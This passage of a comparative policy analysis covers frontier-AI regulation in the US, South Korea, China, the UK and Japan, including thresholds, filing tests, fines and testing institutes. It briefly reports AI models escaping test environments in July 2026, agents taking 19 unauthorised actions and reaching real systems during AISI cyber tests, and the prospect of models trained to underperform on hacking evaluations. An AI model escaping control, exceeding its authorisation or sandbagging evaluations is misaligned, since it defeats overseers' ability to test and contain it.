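Customers face the same uncertainty. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* concluded that businesses might need open models that they control, or should avoid the newest models. A company can keep running an open-weight model it has already downloaded, regardless of what the Commerce Department tells the model's developer. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so unpredictable American controls could help the competitors that the administration most wants to beat.

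Secrecy also makes it impossible to rule out favouritism. The Defense Department had been in a legal dispute with Anthropic since February, and Thierer feared that "politically unfavored actors" would have to pull their models at short notice. The administration may have treated Anthropic as it would any other company, but it cannot show this without published criteria.

The government has good reasons to classify some of the material. A public set of hacking tests would show attackers which skills the government worries about, and developers could train their models to do badly on them. These reasons don't apply to the procedure, so the government could keep the test questions secret and still publish the deadlines, the qualifications for trusted partners and the way to appeal. In September the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued to obtain information about the framework, according to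 *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026).

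## South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea supports and regulates its AI industry through a single statute, the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act imposes safety duties on developers of the most powerful models. Unlike the American test, the Korean test for which models are covered is public, but a model must meet all three of its conditions. The Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces the Act, does not appear to have named any model that meets them. Most complaints from companies concern other parts of the Act. The ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

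### Industrial policy with duties attached

The Act's purpose is to protect human rights and dignity and improve the quality of life while "strengthening national competitiveness", according to CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). It pursues this through "essential regulations" that support sound AI development and trust. This resembles the EU's argument that people will adopt AI more readily if they trust it.

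Much of the Act is about helping the AI industry grow. It directs the government to support AI research, make training data easier to obtain, help companies build data centres and give small firms priority in support programmes. It also offers incentives for foreign AI experts to come to South Korea and provides for an AI safety research institute.

For 2027, the ministry plans to spend more than 6 trillion won (about $4 billion) on AI performance and infrastructure and less than 30 billion won (about $20 million) on AI safety and trust, a 224-fold difference, according to 박 (2026), in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*. Safety rules need less public money than data centres because developers pay most of the cost of complying, but ministry staff still have to read what developers submit.

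Sangchul Park's *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026) attributes South Korea's initial move towards an EU-style law partly to the institutional incentives of the leading regulatory agency. The ministry then drafted an enforcement decree to fill in the law's details. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* explains that the ministry designed the draft to prioritise promoting AI and to reduce uncertainty and compliance costs. Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion* (2025) describes the principle as "minimum necessary regulation".

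### Duties for generative AI and high-impact uses

Most businesses will encounter the Act through its transparency rules. A company that offers a product based on generative AI must tell users so in advance and label what the product generates. These duties also apply to a start-up that builds a chatbot on another company's model. For ordinary content, the label can be a machine-readable watermark, as long as the company also tells the user once in a form that people can notice. Deepfakes always need a label that people can recognise. There are exceptions where the use of AI is obvious or the company uses it only for its own internal work.

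The Act also regulates certain uses of AI, regardless of the model. It lists ten areas, including energy, drinking water, health care, transport, hiring, loans and the assessment of pupils. A system in one of these areas is "high-impact" if it could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights. The ministry's guidelines generally exclude systems where a qualified person properly reviews the output and makes the final decision. Companies with high-impact systems must manage the risks, explain the results, protect users, supervise the system and keep records for five years. When the Act took effect, the government thought no domestic service was high-impact, though highly automated cars might be later, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*.

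These rules partly follow the proposal to regulate uses instead of models. Andrew Eichen writes in an IAPP article that, under the guidelines, a company that integrates a general-purpose model into a high-impact system becomes a developer itself. A hospital supplier that turns a general language model into a diagnostic tool would therefore have a developer's duties for that tool, as well as its duties for offering it.

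### Three conditions for high-performance models

The safety duties for models themselves are in Article 32 of the Act, and Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) traces the test to Article 24 of the decree. A developer has these duties only if its model meets all of the following conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 FLOP in total
- it uses state-of-the-art technology
- it could have widespread and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights

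In South Korea, a model must cross the compute threshold and meet other conditions before the stricter duties apply. In the EU, crossing the threshold is enough to create a presumption that the stricter duties apply, and the Commission can also designate a model below it.

| Model | Training compute | State of the art? | Widespread effects possible? | EU stricter tier | South Korean safety duties |
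|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New leading model | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | Yes | Yes | Presumed | Yes |
| Former leader, since overtaken | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | No | Yes | Presumed, but the provider can contest it | No |
| New, efficiently trained model | 4 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes | Yes | Presumed | No |
| Small distilled model | 5 × 10^24 FLOP | Yes | Yes | Only if the Commission designates it | No |

The combined test has one advantage over a fixed compute threshold. Older models stop being state of the art as leading models improve, so the number of models with safety duties need not grow each year, even if the ministry never changes the 10^26 figure. Erben and colleagues wanted the EU to update its threshold for much the same purpose.

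Unlike the EU's rules, the test also gives developers the benefit of the doubt. An EU provider above the threshold has the stricter duties until it persuades the Commission otherwise. In South Korea, a developer can calculate its compute, but the other two conditions are matters of judgement. A developer that considers its model slightly behind the leaders could conclude that it has no duties, and nothing would happen unless the ministry disagreed.

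The efficient and distilled models in the table are the bigger problem, because either could be as capable as the new leading model and the ministry has no way to bring them under Article 32. An EU-style power to designate models would solve this without lowering the threshold for other models.

Critics with opposite aims object to the compute threshold. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite* argues that a threshold ten times the EU's ensures that "very few models will ever meet the criteria". ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from a Washington think tank, calls for removing compute as a criterion because it does not reliably predict risk. ITIF wants the safety institute to test models already in use in high-impact sectors and publish the results. Those tests would produce better evidence than a compute figure, but only after the public had started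 using the models.

### How many models qualify

In January 2026, Asia News Network expected the technical thresholds to cover only "a very limited set of advanced models". The ministry does not seem to have published a list of these models, and no developer is publicly known to have submitted safety documents under Article 32.

Kumar and Manning expect dozens of models to exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, so the compute condition alone would probably not keep the number of models subject to the safety duties at zero for long. Whether the duties apply to any of these models therefore depends mostly on how the ministry interprets the other two conditions.

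Developers also still lack some of the detail they need to comply. In July 2026, the ministry published a draft notice on how to carry out the safety duties, but it had not adopted the notice by late October, according to *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (박, 2026). As of early December, the duties are in force but largely untested.

### The duties in detail

A developer whose model meets all three conditions must manage its risks throughout the model's life. According to Eichen, the decree and guidelines divide this work into three steps. First, the developer identifies hazards, using research, past incidents and adversarial tests. It then assesses how severe and likely each one is, and updates the assessment every quarter. The assessors must be independent of the development, business and marketing teams. Finally, the developer reduces the risks in order of priority and repeats the assessment to check that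 its measures worked.

The developer must also set up a system for detecting and handling safety incidents, with a dedicated team. The developer has to report an incident to the ministry within 24 hours of learning about it. A report on its initial response is due within seven days, and one on how it resolved the problem within 15. The 24-hour deadline is much shorter than the usual ones in California and New York.

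South Korea also defines an incident more broadly than California does. The definition covers events that significantly affect life, safety, fundamental rights or public safety, and the examples include loss of control and the exposure of personal data. An escape like those OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 could qualify if the model met the three conditions and the effects were significant.

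Within three months of determining that a model qualifies, the developer must send the ministry documents on its risk management and incident response. It must report again within a month if a modification makes the model riskier or it discovers new risks. The ministry can see how a developer handles risk, but outsiders can't compare these documents the way they can compare the safety frameworks that California requires large developers to publish.

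Downstream companies can take over these duties if they modify a model substantially, for example by fine-tuning it in a way that changes its risks or by connecting it to a high-impact system. The Korean approach could cover a company that removes a model's safeguards using little compute, while the EU's threshold of one-third of the original compute would not. But the Korean approach is harder for small firms to apply, because they have to judge how risky their changes are instead of counting operations.

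Much of this detail comes from the guidelines, which Eichen describes as interpretive rather than binding. The Act also defines an AI developer as a company that develops *and provides* AI. A laboratory that used a powerful model only in-house might argue that it does not provide AI, so South Korea may have the same gap as the EU for models that never reach the market.

### Foreign developers, fines and the grace period

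The Act applies to foreign companies whose AI affects users in South Korea. A company with no address there must appoint a local representative if it meets any one of these tests:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $700 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $7 million) in the previous year
- an average of more than a million Korean users a day over the last three months of the year

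A company already fined for defying the ministry must also appoint a representative. The representative submits safety documents and deals with the ministry on the company's behalf. This gives officials a contact in the country, which matters because many leading models come from American and Chinese developers.

The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. For a company with revenue of 1 trillion won, that is:

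30 million ÷ 1 trillion = 0.003%

The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be a thousand times South Korea's, and a large developer would be more concerned about the embarrassment of a Korean fine than the money. The ministry can fine companies that fail to tell users that a product uses AI or to appoint a domestic representative. For most other breaches, it first issues a corrective order, and a company risks a fine only if it ignores the order.

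The ministry has announced a grace period of at least a year for investigations and fines. Shin & Kim report that it will investigate during this time only in exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights violations. The lawyer 이 (2026) points out that the Act's obligations already apply despite the grace period.

The EU also gave model providers a year without fines, but it fixed the end date in law. South Korea's grace period will last "at least a year", so companies don't know when enforcement will start, and those that expect an extension have little reason to spend money on compliance now. But the grace period helps start-ups because they can ask the ministry questions without fearing that the answers will lead to a fine.

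### Too unclear for companies, too weak for critics

*AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026) reports that the ministry's help desk had received 461 online enquiries by September, including 212 about transparency and 117 about high-impact status. Companies' confusion is therefore mainly about everyday products rather than the largest models.

The Act puts the labelling duty on AI businesses in general, while the guidelines put it on the company that serves the user. A legal expert quoted by 조 objected that invisible watermarks should be the model developer's job, because the developer has the technical means to add them. A start-up that uses the model through an API may lack those means.

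The Federation of Korean Industries, which represents large companies, requested 19 changes in October. It wanted a clear rule for AI tools that companies use only internally, and argued that a company that turns a general-purpose product into a high-impact one should be responsible for the risks. It also pointed out that developers only have to *make an effort* to give downstream companies the information they need, and asked for a binding duty to replace the requirement to publish safety measures on a website. This duty would be stricter for developers than the current rule, and EU law already requires model providers to supply such information.

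Others worry that the Act does not protect the people whom AI affects. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reports an example from Kang Ji-won, a lawyer, of a bank that builds its own AI to assess loan applications. The bank provides loans, not AI, so it could argue that it is not an AI business and need not tell applicants how it assessed them. An applicant who doesn't know that AI was involved is unlikely to challenge the result. Kang said the Act should rule out this reading, but did not claim that the bank would be exempt. At the same event, Jung Jun-hwa of the National Assembly's research service criticised the Act for saying too little about compensation and about how developers and operators share liability. He still wanted an assessment of costs and benefits before any new rules.

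The federation excluded high-impact systems from the relief it wanted for internal tools, which makes its request easier to reconcile with Kang's concern. Lawmakers could exempt a company's document search tool while still covering its loan assessments.

In September the ministry began revising its guideline on high-impact AI to reduce the confusion. It was less receptive to calls for caution. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, argued that slowing down has different implications for a country trying to catch up than for one in the lead, according to 박 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지*. He wanted faster research and adoption, along with effective safeguards.

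### Amendments in 2026

The Act's first amendments took effect on 21 July 2026 and mainly added support. Public bodies must now consider AI products first when buying, and the state must help people at risk of being left behind by AI, according to 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…'세계 두 번째' 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026).

*고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) describes nine more bills that members of the National Assembly proposed between 22 June and 3 August. One would let the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety, and could cover the efficient models that Article 32 does not. Another would have developers add machine-readable labels and service companies add visible ones, which would address the start-ups' difficulty with watermarks. Neither appears to have become law by early December.

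A study group that the ministry ran for about eight months has meanwhile drafted its own changes. The group would clarify the Act's confusing terms for developers, operators and users but keep regulation to a minimum, according to *AI기본법 '용어 정비·최소규제 유지' 가닥…에이전트는 현재 법제로* (박, 2026). AI agents would fall under existing law and voluntary guidelines for now. The group's reasons included fierce global competition and the lack of notable problems so far. The lack of notable problems is a weak reason, because the ministry has investigated only in exceptional cases and outsiders cannot see what developers report.

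There are no publicly known fines under the Act. The grace period could end as early as 22 January 2027. Some people have asked the ministry to extend it, but the ministry has not announced a decision.

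## China's rules for generative AI services

China's main rules for generative AI, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, took effect on 15 August 2023. They have no compute threshold and apply when a company offers the public a service that generates content such as text, images, audio or video. If the service could influence public opinion, the company must also assess its security and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. More than a thousand services have gone through this filing system. The rules mostly concern the content that models produce and barely address severe risks such as weapons or loss of control.

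### Public availability as the test

Article 2 of AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) limits the rules to services for the public in mainland China. It excludes companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. A developer could therefore train a model with 10^27 FLOP and spend a year using it to write its own software without any duty under the Measures, while a start-up that offers a small chatbot to the public has duties from the first day.

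This test suits the regulator's main concern, which is online content. Sheehan's *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* shows that the CAC's earlier rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes grew out of the Communist Party's worries about such content. A model that nobody outside the company can use is unlikely to spread forbidden content. The exclusion also lets researchers experiment without paperwork. According to MERICS's *China's censors back down on generative AI*, it also covers tools for medical diagnosis or industrial automation if the public cannot use them.

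It is less clear whether the rules cover companies that supply models to others. The Measures treat access through an API as a service. But Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, cite an expert opinion on the CAC's WeChat account that supports companies and institutions supplying the technology to one another. The rules probably cover a developer that sells API access to anyone who signs up, but not one that builds a model for a single steelmaker.

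The rules define a provider as someone who uses generative AI to offer a service. This definition does not clearly cover a developer that only publishes an open-weight model for others to run. If the developer also runs a public chatbot on the same model, the rules cover the chatbot.

The Measures apply to foreign services that serve people in mainland China. Under Article 20, the CAC can have other agencies block any of these services that break the rules.

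### Development and security as equal aims

Article 3 commits the state to "placing equal emphasis on development and security" and to regulation that is tolerant, cautious and graded by type of service. Articles 5 and 6 add support for new applications, domestic chips and software, shared computing power and public training data. These are policy statements without budgets, and a company could hardly use them to avoid a duty.

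Officials justified the Measures in the regulator's published answers to journalists, writing that generative AI had created economic and social opportunities but also problems with false information, personal data, security and bias. They also cited Xi Jinping's call to value general AI, build an environment for innovation and guard against risks.

Providers must take their training data and underlying models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. They must label generated images and video and work to prevent discrimination. Their services must also uphold "Core Socialist Values", which rules out incitement to overthrow the socialist system and content that harms the nation's image. The EU, American and South Korean rules impose no comparable political duty. A provider that discovers illegal output must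 stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities.

### What changed between the draft and the final text

The CAC had published a much stricter draft on 11 April 2023, which DigiChina translated as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023).

| Subject | April 2023 draft | Final Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Research and internal use | No explicit exclusion | Outside the rules |
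| Security assessment and filing | Every public service, before launch | Only services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Training data | Provider must be able to ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Provider must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Provider must take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
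| Forbidden output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop it, correct the model and report it, with no fixed deadline |
| Profiling of users | Banned | No specific ban |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,000) where no other law sets a penalty | None beyond those in other laws |

The most valuable change for developers was that the final text requires them to try to make output accurate, while the draft required them to guarantee it. Language models sometimes produce false statements however carefully a company trains them, so every developer would have broken the draft's rule. Under the final text, a developer can defend itself by showing what it did to make the model more accurate.

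Some of the other concessions are smaller than they look. The Library of Congress (2023) notes that the final text no longer holds providers responsible for the legitimacy of their data sources, but Article 7 still requires them to use lawful ones. Dropping the fines also made little difference, because regulators can still suspend a service, which would cost most companies far more than 100,000 yuan.

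Officials did not explain the changes when they answered journalists' questions, so the likely reasons come from outside observers. In a history of Chinese AI policy, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) writes that the government felt it had fallen behind. ChatGPT had outclassed Chinese products, American export controls threatened the supply of chips, and the economy had grown by only 3.1% in 2022. Scholars held roundtables and published proposed amendments, while Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, became the second signatory of the final text. An article by the legal scholar Zhang Linghan, titled "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security," reflected the new mood.

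### What a developer does before launch

The draft required companies to complete the security assessment and filing before launch, but Article 17 of the final text does not specify when they must do so. Article 17 relies on an older algorithm registry, which let companies file up to ten working days after a service started, according to Sheehan. In practice, filing works more like approval. Sun and Zeng cite a report that eleven companies had "received approval" to offer their services to the public by 4 September 2023, less than three weeks after the Measures took effect.

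A national standard, translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), sets out what the assessment should cover. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and built on a technical document from February 2024. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei's cloud business and DeepSeek helped draft it. The standard is formally a recommendation, but its stated purpose includes supporting the filing system, so a company that ignored it would take a considerable risk.

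Before collecting training data from a website, a company preparing a chatbot checks a random sample and rejects the site if more than 5% of the content is illegal or otherwise harmful. It repeats the check after collection and filters everything that remains. Assessors then read at least 4,000 items, of which 96% must be acceptable, and run automated checks on at least 10% of the data, of which 98% must pass.

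Next, the company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks. It needs at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks that concern political content or discrimination, and 20 for each of the other 14:

17 × 50 + 14 × 20 = 1,130

The company can distribute the remaining 870 questions as it likes. At least 90% of the answers that assessors sample must be free of all 31 risks, so if they sample 1,000 answers, up to 100 may fail. Although the law applies because the company offers a public service, the standard applies this pass rate to the model's raw output, so a company cannot pass by adding a filter to a model that would otherwise fail.

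The company also needs two sets of at least 500 questions each to test when the model refuses to answer. The model should refuse everything in one set and answer everything in the other, which includes questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroes. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance vendor, assessors draw 300 questions from each set. The model must refuse at least 285 of those it should refuse, and no more than 15 of those it should answer. A developer therefore risks failing the test if its model refuses every question about Chinese history.

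After launch, the company must keep updating its test questions monthly and its library of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords weekly. It must also reassess the model after important changes.

The checks need not cost much. Reading 4,000 texts at a minute each takes about 67 hours. Retraining a model that fails, or waiting for officials, could cost far more. Companies can practise for the Chinese standard's tests, unlike the secret American tests of cyber capability. But CAC teams have also run their own audits, focusing strongly on politically sensitive questions, according to the Carnegie Endowment. CSET doubts that officials can enforce the standard's strictest parts when competition is fierce and companies update their models quickly.

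### Which services file, and how many have done so

The procedure depends on whether a company runs its own model or uses one that another company has already filed. The hypothetical cases below assume that the two public services could influence public opinion.

| Service | Procedure |
|---|---|
| A developer's public chatbot, based on its own model | Security assessment and national filing |
| A start-up's public travel assistant, which calls that model through an API | Registration with the local internet regulator |
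| A bank's assistant for its own staff | None under the Measures |
| A powerful model that a laboratory is still testing | None under the Measures |

Local registration spares a start-up from repeating the developer's work, which is what supporters of duties on developers hope for. It is available to companies that call a filed model directly, so a company that fine-tunes the model first may need its own filing.

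By 31 October 2026, companies had completed 1,245 national filings and 955 local registrations, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The national figure counts services, and one developer may file several. Companies completed 64 of the national filings in 2023 and 238 in 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment, and 446 in 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). They completed the remaining 497 in the first ten months of 2026. Every service must show users the filed model's name and number.

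### New rules, but no general AI law

China has since added more specific binding rules. Measures that took effect in September 2025 require AI-generated content to carry both a visible notice and a hidden tag in the file's metadata. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law followed in January 2026, with provisions on AI and fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), according to Longterm Wiki. The amendments matter for the Interim Measures because Article 21 of the Measures refers to that law for penalties.

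Separate measures for AI that imitates human interaction, such as virtual companions, took effect in July 2026. The law firm Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026) describes the system of AI rules as largely complete with this addition.

That month, officials also announced that the first stage of a clean-up campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). That is over six times the number of filings and registrations completed by October. Some of these products will have broken rules other than the filing and registration requirements, but the gap suggests that many companies launch products without filing or registering them.

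A general AI law has taken longer. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but dropped it from the 2025 plan, according to Geopolitechs. The Carnegie Endowment attributes the delay to the government's wish to promote development and a preference for amending existing rules step by step.

Chinese authorities returned to the idea of an AI law in 2026. In March, the head of the national legislature's standing committee promised more research on AI legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026). In May, the State Council promised to accelerate "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence", in a plan quoted by the National Law Review. The areas it named include data, computing power and algorithms, according to MLex's *China State Council puts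 AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). In July, the planning agency also called for faster work on an AI law. China does not appear to have passed one by early December 2026.

### How far the rules cover severe risks

The 31 risks in the national standard fall into five groups: political and other prohibited content, discrimination, commercial violations, harm to other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medicine. No group is devoted to weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or loss of control, all of which signatories of the EU's code of practice must assess.

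An answer that explained how to make a poison could fail the standard's tests because it endangers someone's health or because another law prohibits it. But the developer does not have to check whether its model could guide a skilled person through an entire weapons project, or whether an agent would break out of a test environment. The standard also requires companies to look for hidden backdoors in a model and guard against malicious inputs, but these measures do more to protect the service than to limit what a powerful model could do.

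A 90% pass rate also suits offensive content better than dangerous knowledge. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that Chinese regulators relaxed partly because a chatbot's answer reaches one person, not the millions a social media post can reach. That reasoning does not extend to weapons, because one user may be enough to cause serious harm.

Because the Interim Measures exclude internal use, they also do not require Chinese developers to take any precautions against an unreleased model escaping from a test, as an OpenAI model did in July 2026.

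Chinese work on these dangers has so far been mostly voluntary. Around the time DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, sixteen companies announced safety commitments similar to those developers worldwide had made in Seoul the year before. A national AI safety association followed within weeks. Two bodies under the CAC have also published a safety framework, which could preview future standards and possibly regulations, according to an analysis reproduced by Longterm Wiki.

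### Burden and growth

The Carnegie Endowment calls the technical standards "still highly burdensome", although they gave developers a clearer way to comply. The political tests are the hardest part to predict because forbidden topics change with events. The minimum number of questions and keywords is the same for developers of every size, so a small company can save the most money by building on another developer's filed model.

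The industry has nevertheless grown quickly. China had 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, about 2.4 times as many as a year earlier (Cao, 2026, *China records sharp rise in number of generative AI users*). Founders set up 55,000 generative AI companies in the first half of 2026, 28% more than a year earlier (MLex, *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026*). Chinese developers also make the best open-weight models. This is strong evidence that a country can have both compulsory filing and a strong AI industry.

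It is hard to tell how much faster the industry would have grown without filing. The Measures took effect across mainland China at once, so there is no similar group of Chinese companies without them to compare. The effect of filing is also hard to separate from other events. Local governments and state-owned companies rushed to adopt DeepSeek's models, while American chip controls held developers back. Venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the year to the first quarter of 2025, and the Carnegie Endowment names regulatory scrutiny as one cause, alongside slow growth and geopolitics.

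The success of open-weight models is particularly weak evidence that filing is harmless, because the Measures do not cover training these models and may not cover publishing their parameters. The models' success could equally show that China was wise to exempt research.

The rising number of filings is also ambiguous, because companies must file to run a public chatbot. The number would rise with demand even if the procedure were slow and expensive, and it excludes companies that gave up. The CAC's announcement gives no figures for rejected applications or waiting times, so it is unclear whether a typical start-up waits two weeks or nine months.

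## The United Kingdom and Japan without binding duties on models

The British and Japanese governments also want strong AI industries and accept that the most capable models carry severe risks, but neither has placed binding safety duties on developers. The UK relies on its existing regulators and on tests that developers agree to. In 2024 its government promised a law for the most powerful models, but it has not yet introduced one. Japan's 2025 AI law is mainly meant to promote the technology and contains no fines.

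### The 2023 white paper

In March 2023 the UK government published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a white paper, which is a formal statement of policy without legal force. It set out five principles: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest harmful decisions. Existing regulators would apply them in their own fields, so the financial regulator would deal with a bank's lending software and the medicines regulator with a diagnostic tool. This is close to what Arthur Mensch and Andrew Ng wanted, because the rules apply to uses of AI rather than to the models themselves.

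The government's main reason for not legislating was that a "heavy-handed and rigid approach can stifle innovation and slow AI adoption". It also expected to know more later. Lewis Silkin's *UK Government adopts pro-innovation regulatory approach in new AI White Paper* (2023) describes a strong focus on collecting evidence, learning from experience and adapting as the technology changes. Even the regulators did not have to apply the principles. The government asked for views on a legal duty to have "due regard" to them, but the law firm Wiggin noted that the duty might come only when parliamentary time allowed.

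The arrangement works best where a regulator already has strong powers over how a model is being used. In January 2026, people were using xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexual images of real people and posting them on X. Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened an investigation into X under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. But Ofcom said it could not investigate images made in the separate Grok app, because of how the Act treats chatbots. No British regulator is responsible for general-purpose models as such, so similar gaps are likely to recur.

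The government kept its approach after the consultation, as Brown (2024) explains in *Publication of UK Government's response to 2023 White Paper on AI Regulation*. However, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation: government response*, from the science department (DSIT), has a section on whether developers of highly capable general-purpose models should have new responsibilities. The department accepted that every country would eventually need legislation, once the risks were better understood, so from February 2024 the British dispute was mostly about when to legislate.

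### The promised bill

Labour won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that month, which lists the government's planned legislation, repeated the aim in vaguer terms, but no bill followed. Ministers postponed the legislation in 2025, reportedly because they did not want to diverge from the Trump administration, and a separate dispute over copyright took up much of the time they had for AI.

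In early 2026 the UK government still preferred to regulate AI where people use it. Members of Parliament proposed amendments to single out AI in the incident-reporting rules of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services and their suppliers. According to the debate reproduced in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*, the minister urged them to withdraw the amendments because the bill was "technology-agnostic".

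That position weakened after the escapes of July 2026. In August, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended voluntary testing but would not rule out a legal duty (eWeek, *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*). In September, ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*). A spokesperson also said the existing framework might not always be enough (Business Quarter, 2026, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*). In October, Narayan said, "We will legislate wherever necessary" (Woollacott, 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government that could not agree on how far the rules should go or which risks they should address.

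On 19 October the government tabled an AI amendment to the cyber bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents it as a way to find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with the details left to secondary legislation and a consultation. The opinion writer Smith (2026) reads it much more broadly in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. She says ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refuse. In her reading, a developer could be covered because an energy company or data centre uses its model, even an open-weight one.

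The bill had not become law by early December. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the bill again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law on frontier AI and said that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty, Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. His remarks are hard to reconcile with Smith's reading of the clause and more consistent with ministers meaning to use it only for suppliers of critical services. Either way, a developer that releases a general-purpose model in Britain in December 2026 has no legal duty to test it for severe risks, and the promised bill does not exist.

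### What the AI Security Institute can do

Britain's main safeguard for models themselves is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body founded in 2023. Its staff test whether models can help with cyberattacks or weapons, whether they can act outside human control, and how easily users can defeat their safeguards. Developers give AISI access by agreement, on terms that vary. The voice-AI company ElevenLabs, for example, signed a three-year memorandum giving AISI access to its models for research on whether people can tell they are talking to a machine (MLex's *ElevenLabs gives UK access to models in voice AI safety research deal* (2026)). The American standards agency, NIST, has similar testing agreements, most recently with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*).

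Voluntary access has produced useful evidence. From 25 to 28 July 2026, AISI ran 122 cyber tests on agents powered by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek reports that AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions and that some agents reached real systems. AISI found no resulting harm. It had set up the tests with internet access, tools, credentials and reduced safeguards, so the figures do not show how often the models would misbehave in ordinary use. Both models were already on sale, so customers had them before AISI had these results.

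AISI cannot require any of this. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that AISI is not a regulator and that cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when officials and a company disagree about safety. Suppose AISI tests a model a week before launch and finds it can guide a beginner through an attack on a water company. AISI can warn the developer and tell ministers, but the developer can still launch on schedule. The EU's AI Office could not block the launch either, but it could order the company to restrict the model afterwards.

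The committee published its report on 18 November and listed ten gaps, including the lack of any power to gain access to models, make companies report incidents or halt a deployment. It wants legislation on known risks and a general duty on developers to prevent harm. Its economic argument, which EU legislators also used, is that people and businesses will not adopt AI they do not trust.

### Japan's AI Promotion Act

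Japan's legislature passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it was fully in force by September. Its stated purpose is to improve people's lives and develop the economy through AI research and use. The government had reason to worry about adoption, because the communications ministry had found that about 9% of people in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 46% in the United States and 56% in China.

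The Act has no compute threshold or special tier for powerful models. Under Article 7, companies that develop, provide or use AI should try to use it actively in their business and must cooperate with the government's measures. However, the Act does not list what a company must hand over or set a penalty for refusing to cooperate.

The government's main tool is Article 16, which directs the state to study cases in which improper development or use of AI has infringed people's rights, and then to give companies guidance, advice or information. If a company's image generator produced fake nude pictures of schoolchildren, officials could investigate, tell the company which safeguards to add and publish their findings. If the company ignored them, officials would have to turn to other laws, such as those on privacy, defamation or obscenity.

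Most of the work under the Act so far has been planning. An AI headquarters led by the prime minister and made up of the whole cabinet began meeting in September 2025. That December the government adopted voluntary guidelines for companies and a national AI plan, which aims to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. Japan also has an AI Safety Institute, which works by agreement, as AISI does. Anthropic signed a memorandum of cooperation with it in October 2025.

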